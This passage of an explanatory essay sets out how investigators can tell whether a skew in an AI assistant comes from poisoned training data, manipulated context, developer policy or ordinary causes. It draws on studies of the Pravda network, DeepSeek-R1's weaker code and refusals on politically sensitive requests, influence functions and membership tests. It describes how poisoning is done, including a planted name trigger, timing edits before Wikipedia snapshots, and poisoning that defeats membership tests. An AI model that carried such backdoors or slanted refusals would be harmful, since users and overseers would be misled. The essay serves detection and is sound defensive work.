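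Results varied widely between chatbots around these averages. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 28 came from Copilot, which cited it in 27% of its 104 answers. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it, yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Gemini may have used Pravda pages without citing them, but its errors may also have come from other sources or from guessing, so they are poor evidence of the network's influence.

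The type of question mattered as well:

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

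Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for every type of question. The citations appeared only where mainstream coverage was thin, so they conclude that the chatbots were filling gaps with whatever sources were available.

The pattern fits data voids, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. An assistant is most likely to fetch a planted page when few other pages cover the subject, so a successful campaign would also show up mainly on obscure subjects, as the BBC reporter's hot-dog ranking did. Both causes can also be present at once, when a campaign fills a data void with a false claim.

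Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids. They doubt that this one does, because the network translates pro-Kremlin articles whether or not Western media cover the same subject. This is a reasonable argument about the network's strategy, but it doesn't address how the pages affect an assistant's answers once the assistant finds them.

An attempt to manipulate chatbots is much easier to show than an effect on their answers. The Pravda network's mass translation shows an effort to spread pro-Kremlin claims, but the intended audience may have been human readers. A citation shows only that an assistant found a page. To show an effect, a researcher would need a false answer that would have been correct without the page. Only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and those four might have been wrong without the link.

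About a third of the 30 remaining answers that cited the network presented its claims as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a fabrication more credit than it deserves. Claims of success also need care because Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues note.

Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web versions and did not repeat the questions with web search off. Repeating them would have helped separate the effect of fetched pages from that of poisoned training data.

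A tester could separate the network's influence from guesswork by asking the chatbot about invented claims of the same kind that no website has published, for example about secret laboratories in another country. If the chatbot confirmed those as often as the network's claims, the network's articles would not explain its mistakes.

### Political terms and insecure code

Training can also skew a model's output on tasks that seem unrelated to the training's purpose. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

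CrowdStrike, an American security firm, ran the published model directly, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app. It chose 50 programming tasks and varied only the line in the system prompt that described the customer, for example as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The test called for five answers to each task with each of 121 versions of this line, or 30,250 answers in total. A judge model graded their security from 1 to 5. On a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human expert 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

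In CrowdStrike's tests, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable when the prompt did not describe a customer, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike says mentions of Tibet, Uyghurts or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, although its visible reasoning often included a detailed plan for the task. Since CrowdStrike added no external filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

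The firm also asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The result had a working sign-up form and an administration panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. Repeated requests always produced websites with severe flaws, while similar requests for a football fan club produced milder ones.

CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, but the difference is 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the customer line produced 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250, a simple test gives a z-score of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. A Bonferroni correction for 121 versions would require a p-value below 0.0004. CrowdStrike reports no p-values or correction for multiple tests. Pooling every prompt about Tibet could give stronger evidence than this one example.

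The comparison also changes two things at once, because the Tibet prompt adds an industrial control system as well as a location. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives other figures from CrowdStrike's research, in which about 23% of standard requests, including some for industrial control systems, produced flawed code. Against that rate, the excess for Tibet would be only about 4 percentage points. A fair baseline would be a prompt for the same control system with no location, or in a country that is not politically sensitive.

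The Decoder reports a rate of over 42% for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State. Many developers train models not to help terrorists, so this result suggests that DeepSeek-R1 may write worse code for any group it learned to treat as bad during training, whether or not the group matters to Beijing.

CrowdStrike offers a similar explanation. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and the association may then have affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to identify the cause. The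 Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, presents the same finding as part of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD, 2025).

An attempt to repeat the result failed. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on LessWrong, describes four approaches:

1. asking for code for 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's sensitive terms and a neutral control, and grading it from 1 to 5
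2. replacing the grades with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws
3. testing whether the sensitive terms made the model worse at programming in general
4. using 282 examples from an established set of security tests, with software rather than a language model checking the code for flaws

None of the replication attempts showed a noticeable difference between code written with and without a sensitive term. But the first approach produced only 100 answers per condition. If the true rates of vulnerable code were 19% and 27.2%, it had only about a 28% chance of detecting the difference. In one of the tests, the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a sensitive term, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no background in security. The failed replication is a reason to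 treat CrowdStrike's result as unconfirmed, but it isn't strong evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

If the effect is real, the kind of flaw would help distinguish sabotage from a side effect. Somebody who planted a backdoor to help hackers would want working code with a weakness they know how to exploit. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code written for a financial institution in Tibet had several unrelated flaws and wasn't valid, so it would probably have failed before anyone could attack it. These mistakes fit a general drop in quality better than a planted weakness.

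The training data could provide firmer evidence. Examples that pair Tibet or Falun Gong with insecure code would point to poisoning. If the data contains political lessons but no such examples, a researcher could train a clean model on those lessons alone and see whether its code gets worse for the same customers.

### What human ratings reward

After pretraining, developers turn a model into an assistant by rewarding some answers over others. This can create a preference that nobody intended.

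In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict those choices:

probability that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of answer 2 − score of answer 1))

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores, and applies a penalty to keep it close to the earlier model. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one recommending Brand A and one recommending a rival. If the training works perfectly, then

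new odds of Brand A = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ penalty strength)

If raters prefer the answer with Brand A 55% of the time because they recognise the name, the score difference is about 0.2. An assistant that used to choose Brand A 25% of the time had odds of 1 to 3. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, so the assistant now chooses Brand A about 71% of the time. That is a 46-point increase from raters who leaned towards the brand by only five points. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and raters usually care about much more than the brand, but the example shows how honest ratings can produce a large skew.

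Political leanings can develop in the same way. If raters find one side's arguments slightly more convincing, or the developer's guidelines treat one side's vocabulary as more neutral, the reward model will learn to score that side higher. Similarly, if the guidelines describe the developer's products in flattering terms, the assistant may learn to recommend them.

To distinguish raters' ordinary taste from poisoning, an investigator at the company could check whether the preference for Brand A appears across many raters or comes from a few accounts that nearly always choose it. A broad, mild preference suggests ordinary taste, while an extreme preference in a few accounts suggests that somebody has manipulated the ratings. The investigator could also compare the model before and after it was trained on the ratings, since a preference that was already there cannot have come from them.

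Outsiders usually have neither the ratings nor the earlier model, but they can test a suspected bias towards a developer's own products by asking several companies' assistants the same question. If each assistant favours its own maker, the companies' training or system prompts are a more likely cause than a series of separate attacks. Self-promotion can't explain why an assistant would favour its maker's competitor.

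### What developers decide

Developers also deliberately choose how their models treat a subject. Waight and colleagues mention that Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Google said the system would sometimes "overcompensate" for diversity, so its attempt to correct one skew had introduced a different one.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more systematic evidence from DeepSeek-R1. It compares the model's answers with those of a group of baseline models on 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China and 100 about subjects that are sensitive in American politics. DeepSeek-R1 deviated significantly from the baselines on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones. Most of the baseline models came from Western developers, and the paper warns that a comparison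 with Asian models could give a different result.

A copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show the deviation. If the two copies had the same weights, the cause must have been outside the model, such as a filter or a system prompt. Amazon might instead have hosted a different version. The refusals CrowdStrike observed came from weights it ran itself, so DeepSeek may use both kinds of control, one built into the model and the other added to its own service. Comparing the official service, Amazon's copy and the raw weights on the same questions would show which control affects which answers.

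Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. In Messing's later comparison of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Ordinary training data produces a different pattern, in which models from several developers become more favourable to China when the question is in Chinese. A developer's policy is more likely to produce a skew that is large in every language and limited to that developer's models. Such a skew isn't conclusive evidence of a policy, because a Chinese company may also train on more Chinese text.

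*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, meaning a recurring pattern of internal activity, linked to alignment with the Chinese government. It appears in Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and in a small model that DeepSeek made by further training a Qwen3 base model. The paper uses 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan's status and press freedom to measure how the feature affects answers. The DeepSeek model may have inherited the feature from its Qwen3 base, so finding it in both models isn't evidence that the two companies developed it independently. The feature's presence also doesn't show whether a developer's policy, ordinary data or poisoning caused it.

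A developer that trains its model to favour a government uses the same technique as a poisoner, and the model's answers alone can't show whether the developer approved the training. The developer's records could show this if they contain either an instruction to follow the official line or slanted examples that nobody there can account for.

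## Tracing a skew to its cause

In the paired test, the shopping assistant's 10-point skew towards Brand A had a p-value of about 0.007, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But a significance test can't show that anyone did anything wrong. The p-value would be just as small if Brand A led only because it is better known.

### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on two competing explanations:

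odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

The figures in this example are invented. Before testing anything, an investigator assigns starting probabilities, called priors, of 1% to poisoned data, 4% to manipulated context and 95% to ordinary causes. Attacks can fail, so the investigator expects either kind of tampering to produce a clear skew with probability 0.8. Ordinary causes would produce one with probability 0.2. Once a clear skew appears, the odds of poisoning against ordinary causes are 1/95 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/95, or about 1 to 24.

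To compare all three explanations at once, the investigator multiplies each prior by the probability of the skew:

- poisoned data: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008
- manipulated context: 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032
- ordinary causes: 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.190

Dividing each product by their total, 0.230, gives about 3%, 14% and 83%. Tampering of either kind is now more than three times as likely as before, but ordinary causes are still much more likely because their prior probability was so much higher.

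The odds of poisoned data versus manipulated context also stay at 1 to 4, since both explanations predict the skew equally well. Measuring the same skew more precisely won't tell them apart. The investigator needs a test for which they predict different results.

### Changing one thing at a time

Such a test changes one possible cause and measures the skew again. It makes sense to start with the cheapest changes.

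| Intervention | What it separates | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace the context | Text in the context from the weights | Control of the system prompt and memory; outsiders can sometimes query the same model through an API |
| Turn retrieval off | Fetched pages from the rest of the context | A search setting, or the operator's logs |
| Compare versions and dates of onset | A recent change from an old preference | Older versions, or saved answers |
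| Substitute another beneficiary | A preference for Brand A from a general habit | Questions and answers |
| Retrain without the suspect data | That data from the rest of the training | Training data, code and computing power |

To test whether the context caused a skew, it is safer to replace text than to delete it, because emptying the system prompt also removes the operator's harmless instructions and any backdoor trigger they happened to contain. An operator can reduce this problem by changing one sentence at a time. In the Grok case, only xAI could have compared answers with and without the altered prompt.

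Another useful test is to copy a suspicious sentence into the context of an unrelated model. If that model also starts to favour Brand A, the sentence can steer an assistant without poisoned weights. If only the suspect assistant reacts, the sentence may be activating a backdoor.

An operator that keeps logs can test whether a fetched web page caused a skew by replaying the conversation with only that page removed. If the skew disappears, the page caused it, but this doesn't prove manipulation, because the page could be an honest review.

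Suppose a model was updated in June and began to favour Brand A that month. If an older version, given the same context today, shows no skew, the June update is the likely cause. If the older version now favours Brand A but didn't in May, something outside the weights has changed. Dates can also rule out a supplier, since data that arrived in July can't have caused a skew that began in June.

To test whether the skew favors a particular brand, the investigator can swap the names of Brand A and Brand C in the product descriptions that the assistant compares. If the assistant still prefers the drill labeled Brand A, the drill's features don't explain the preference. The brand's fame may explain it, so the substitute should be about as famous as Brand A. In the study of secret loyalties, substituting other politicians worked only when the auditors already suspected the right one.

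Retraining the model without a suspect dataset is the most direct test of that dataset, but the result can mislead. If one supplier provided nearly all the examples about drills, leaving them out could remove any preference about drills, including an honest one. The developer should therefore replace them with clean examples on the same subject. The experiment with Chinese state media used a similar control, comparing scripted articles with unscripted ones from the same press.

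Two training runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the suspect data, such as the order of the examples. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show how closely a developer can match two runs. They took a copy of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters, saved before its last stage of pretraining. They repeated that stage with the same text in the same order, replacing only about 0.2% of the passages, and used the developer's finished model as the control. A company could do the same from the last copy it saved before the suspect data arrived, which takes much less computation than starting again.

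### The example continued

The investigator now empties the context, and the skew persists. That result has a probability of 0.95 if someone poisoned the data, 0.05 if someone manipulated the context, and 0.95 if the cause is ordinary. The developer then retrains the model without one supplier's data, and the skew vanishes. The probabilities of that result, for the same three causes in the same order, are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

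| Stage | Poisoned data | Manipulated context | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| The assistant shows a skew | 3% | 14% | 83% |
| The skew persists without the context | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| The skew vanishes without one supplier's data | 43% | 0.5% | 57% |

Emptying the context nearly rules out manipulated context but doesn't separate poisoning from ordinary causes, because both would give the same result. Retraining multiplies the odds of poisoning against ordinary causes by 18. Over the three steps, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 1 × 18 = 72. This is strong evidence for poisoning, but the odds started at 1 to 95, so an ordinary cause remains slightly more likely.

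The result depends heavily on the prior. If manipulated context stays at 4% and ordinary causes take up the rest, the same evidence gives:

| Prior for poisoned data | Probability after all three steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 89% |

Nobody knows how often companies or governments poison commercial models, so careful readers can accept every test result and still disagree about the conclusion. A report that gives the likelihood ratio of 72 lets them apply their own priors. An investigator who raises the prior because the supplier has a contract with Brand A should say so, and shouldn't count the contract again as evidence.

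The likelihoods are also open to dispute. Some honest suppliers have one-sided data, for example because their examples come from a shop that mostly sells Brand A. If that raises the probability of the retraining result under ordinary causes from 0.05 to 0.2, the probability of poisoning falls to 16%.

The number of attempts matters, as it does when screening many brands. If the developer left out each of 20 suppliers in turn and the results were independent, a skew with an ordinary cause would have about a 64% chance of vanishing at least once. After allowing for all 20 attempts, the probability of poisoning would be about 6%.

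### From a supplier to single examples

Even when one supplier's data is responsible, it may contain thousands of examples. Leaving them out one at a time would mean retraining the model thousands of times. An influence function estimates the effect of each omission without retraining.

The calculation uses gradients. The gradient of an example is a list of numbers, one for each weight, showing which way and how strongly the example pushes that weight. The investigator computes the gradient of the suspect answer as well, here a recommendation of Brand A, and combines the two:

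influence ≈ gradient of the answer × H⁻¹ × gradient of the example

H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the loss curves as the weights change together. Leaving H aside, suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient of the answer is (2, 1). A training example with the gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so it made the answer more probable. One with the gradient (−1, 0.5) scores −1.5, so it made the answer less probable.

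Inverting H exactly is impractical for a large model because the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. In 2023, Anthropic published a faster approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Li (2026) uses this approximation in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* to look for poisoned fine-tuning examples without knowing the trigger.

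Li fine-tuned T5-small, a very small model, on 50,000 examples. In 1,000 of them, "James Bond" replaced a person's name and the label was positive regardless of the text. The method measures how much each training example influences the model's predictions on test sentences. It then reverses the meaning of those sentences, for instance by adding "Sorry, NOT" to the front, and measures again. An ordinary example's influence should change direction when the meaning does, but a poisoned example's influence should stay strong and keep its direction, because it trained the model to react to the name and ignore the rest of the text.

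When the method used only one way of reversing the sentences, it flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. That is little better than picking at random, since 2% of the data was poisoned. Li then combined six ways of rewording the sentences and tested them on 1,000 examples, 3.3% of them poisoned. One rule caught every poisoned example, and 66% of its flags were correct. A stricter rule caught 91% and raised no false alarms. Li reports 95.0% accuracy for the stricter rule, but the other figures imply about 99.7%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

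This second test took up to four hours on one A100 GPU. At the same speed, testing all 50,000 examples would take about eight days. The full method needed too much memory to run on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A simpler version caught all the poisoned examples, but its precision of 5.9% means it flagged about 85% of the data.

Li also retrained models without the flagged examples. In a test on maths problems, 15 of the 100 most suspicious examples were poisoned, and removing all 100 stopped the planted response completely. Li had poisoned 1% of the roughly 7,500 training problems, so about 60 poisoned examples should have remained. Perhaps a few examples caused most of the effect, or perhaps the second training run differed in some other way, and only repeated runs could show which.

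It is unclear how the method would work for Brand A, because "Which drill should I buy?" has no obvious opposite.

Other researchers have had poor results with influence functions. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, then used several methods to find the 100 training examples most responsible for a suspect answer. Only three to five of the 100 examples picked with influence functions were poisoned, about as many as in a random sample. Nearly all the examples picked with the researchers' own method were poisoned. That method compares the model's internal activity on a training example with its activity on the suspect answer, so it may work best when the poisoned examples share a distinctive trigger. An honest recommendation of Brand A and a planted one could look equally similar to the suspect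 answer.

The amount of computation required is becoming less of an obstacle. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, leave out H and calculate gradients only for the last four layers of the model. They scored all 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 chips. Removing the fifth of the data whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, then training on the rest, made an automated attack on the models' safety rules up to 22% less successful. This shows that gradients can identify harmful data in bulk, but not that they can isolate a handful of responsible examples.

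The list of suspect training examples also depends on how the investigator describes the behaviour. An honest review of Brand A can make its name more probable without making the assistant prefer it to its rivals, so asking why the name appears more often can produce a different list from asking why the assistant prefers the brand. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests for a related mistake by including harmless examples that contain a backdoor's trigger and checking whether the methods wrongly flag them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the question and the method before seeing any results.

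### Did the model train on this text?

Sometimes the investigator has the suspect text but not the training data. Suppose someone finds 100 web pages that praise Brand A in similar words. A membership test estimates whether a model trained on them.

Training a model on a text makes the model assign it a higher probability, so the simplest test for whether a text was in the training data is whether the model predicts it unusually well. But models also predict clichés well, and the signal from any one text is weak in a large dataset. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that this test fails for the average text once the dataset is large enough relative to the model. Better tests compare the model with a reference model that wasn't trained on the text.

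Banaei and colleagues measured how well this can work under nearly ideal conditions. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into OLMo 2's training text. They then compared the model with a version trained without the inserted documents, which no real investigator would have. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, their main test detected only 3.8% of those the model had seen once. The best variant, which used a separate threshold for each type of source, detected 31.4%.

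Collections are much easier to detect. With the same reference, 13 pairs were enough for 80% power at a threshold of 0.05. With a reference that outsiders can download (the model before the last stage), the test needed 87 pairs. The 100 pages about Brand A might therefore be enough, provided the investigator can match each one with a similar page that the model definitely didn't train on. The matching is essential because training on some scientific papers made other papers about 4% more probable per token, and including a paper itself added only about another 2%.

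Nik Khah (2026) is more pessimistic in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*. The study used two families of models with public training data, so the exact number of times each sentence occurred could be counted. For sentences from six novels, the number of copies explained less than 1% of the difference in how easily the two families predicted them. A clear signal appeared only above roughly 1,000 copies, and those sentences were famous and had been in both families' training data many times.

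Differences in method can explain much of the gap between the two studies. Banaei and colleagues tested whole documents with a nearly identical reference model, while Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words with models from different developers. For Brand A, long and distinctive pages would be better evidence than a slogan. If thousands of pages repeat the slogan, the model will learn it whether or not the suspect pages were in the training data.

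Nik Khah also shows that the choice of comparison texts can make a test look more accurate than it is. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for the same famous sentences rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when they were compared with newly written prose instead of lightly edited originals. An investigator who compared promotional pages with neutral reviews could make the same mistake and detect the promotional style instead of whether the model was trained on those pages.

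Fine-tuning data is easier to test because the dataset is smaller and the model from before fine-tuning is a good reference for comparison. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, identified 66.3% of the training texts with a false alarm rate of 1%. That result is for GPT-2, which is small and old by current standards.

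These tests need the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only the model's output text. The tester gives the model the opening of a text, collects many continuations, and measures how closely they match the original.

In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) test whole datasets instead. They ask the model for the next word of a document, with and without similar documents in the context. The extra documents usually help the model predict unfamiliar text but can interfere when it has memorised the text. Across 11 open models, the method separated datasets used in training from other datasets with a score of 0.952 on the same scale. But the other datasets were newer, which may have made them easier to separate.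 Lau and colleagues call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

An attacker can also target membership tests, which check whether a text was in a model's training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) showed that poisoned training data can make a membership test perform much worse than random guessing. An attacker might use this to hide planted text, or to make it look as though a model had trained on an innocent company's pages.

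Data owners can get much stronger evidence if they mark their data in advance. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark a dataset so that a model trained on it learns a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the data. The secret response is random, so the owner can calculate exactly how often a model that hadn't trained on the data would match it by chance. The p-values were below 10⁻⁵⁵ with less than 0.005% of the training text altered. A supplier could use such a mark to show that a model had trained on its data, but the method wouldn't work for unmarked pages.

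A positive membership test shows only that the text was in the training data. Determining whether the text caused the skew requires retraining or a reliable influence estimate.

### Must effective poisoning be detectable?

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that an attacker can't poison a dataset effectively without making the attack detectable. Its method, the Conformal Separability Test, compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean.

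Suppose an image classifier tells military jets from airliners. An attacker adds a small coloured square to some pictures of jets and relabels them as airliners. The tester trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data, then shows both models a jet with the square. For each possible label, the test calculates a p-value, roughly the share of examples in the dataset that fit their own labels no better than this picture fits that label. It keeps the labels with p-values above a chosen threshold, ε.

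With invented p-values and a threshold of 0.05, the result might be:

| Label | Clean data | Suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Jet | 0.60, kept | 0.01, rejected |
| Airliner | 0.02, rejected | 0.70, kept |

The two models have no label in common. For two honest and independent datasets, each model should keep the true label with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so

probability of no common label ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)²

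At a threshold of 0.05, this is 9.75%, so one picture without a common label is weak evidence. Many such pictures would be hard to explain by chance.

The theorem covers only attacks that are effective by Esfandiari and colleagues' definition. An attack is effective on an example if the clean model excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model excludes every other label. The two models then have no plausible label in common, so the test must detect the attack. If a weaker attack raises Brand A from 25% to 65%, all four brands may still be plausible under both models, in which case the test will find nothing unusual.

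The other assumptions also limit its use for investigating chatbots:

- The clean data must be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information.
- The model must choose from a fixed list of labels, while a chatbot can write any answer.
- The attacker must alter existing examples. Someone who publishes new pages for developers to collect is adding examples, which the definition doesn't cover.
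- The tester needs data that is known to be clean. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much is enough.

All the experiments used images. With 1% of the training data poisoned and a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of poisoned pictures in a set of everyday objects and 1.7% in a set of traffic signs. The false alarm rates were 1.6% for the objects and zero for the signs. The test also detected 91% of cases of a subtler attack that makes small changes to many pictures, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

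The test did worse when the attacker poisoned only 0.002% of the pictures of everyday objects. The attack still worked on 69% of pictures, and the test missed 48% of the poisoned pictures. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since some of those attacks may not have met the strict definition of effective, but many people would consider a 69% success rate effective.

Honest data can also produce a positive result. The test assumes that both datasets follow the same pattern, and honest data from a different source can break that assumption. For example, data from a supplier with unusual but genuine customers could fail the test.

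### Cause and intent

Suppose better tracing leads the investigator to 60 examples that recommend Brand A, and the skew disappears when the developer replaces them. The investigator has found the cause, but the supplier may have collected the examples from a shop whose staff honestly recommend the brand.

Harmless-looking data can have effects that nobody planned. Reddy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 innocent examples, many of them lists and maths questions. Attempts to get around the model's safety rules then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The researchers had picked the 100 by their gradients, but the people who wrote them weren't trying to weaken the model's safety. An influence score would be the same whether or not the writers intended the effect.

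Evidence of intent has to come from provenance records, which show how each example was made, where it came from, and who supplied it and when. An ordinary cause is more likely if the 60 examples are transcripts of real sales conversations from before the supplier won the contract, and poisoning is more likely if a contractor wrote them the week after a payment from Brand A.

Edit logs can show changes that are not visible in the finished dataset. Esfandiari and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could alter Wikipedia just before the site makes a scheduled copy for download, so that volunteers have no time to correct the change. The live page might look normal a day later, but its history would still show the edit, when it was made and which account made it. Similar edits just before several copies would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

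Signs of coordination between accounts can also help trace a skew, just as registration times were useful evidence about the political websites that NPR investigated. In a fine-tuning dataset, the equivalent would be several new accounts that contribute praise for Brand A and little else.

Repetition across sources is ambiguous evidence of manipulation, because shops and newspapers often copy text for ordinary reasons. It is more suspicious when supposedly independent reviewers make the same unusual mistake, such as crediting a drill with a feature it doesn't have, or when they hide that they have the same owner.

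The investigator can include such evidence in the calculation. Suppose 40 of the 60 examples came from five accounts opened within the same hour. If the probability of this is 0.5 under poisoning and 0.02 under the other explanations, the likelihood ratio is 25, and the probability of poisoning rises from 43% to about 95%. These figures are also invented, and the result is only as reliable as the estimate of how often honest contributors open accounts together, as colleagues in one office might.

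Even strong evidence of poisoning doesn't identify the person behind it. Brand A benefits from the skew, but a reseller could have planted the examples without Brand A's knowledge, or a rival could have planted them clumsily to discredit it. Payment records and messages between the account holders would be better evidence of who ordered the examples than anything in the model.
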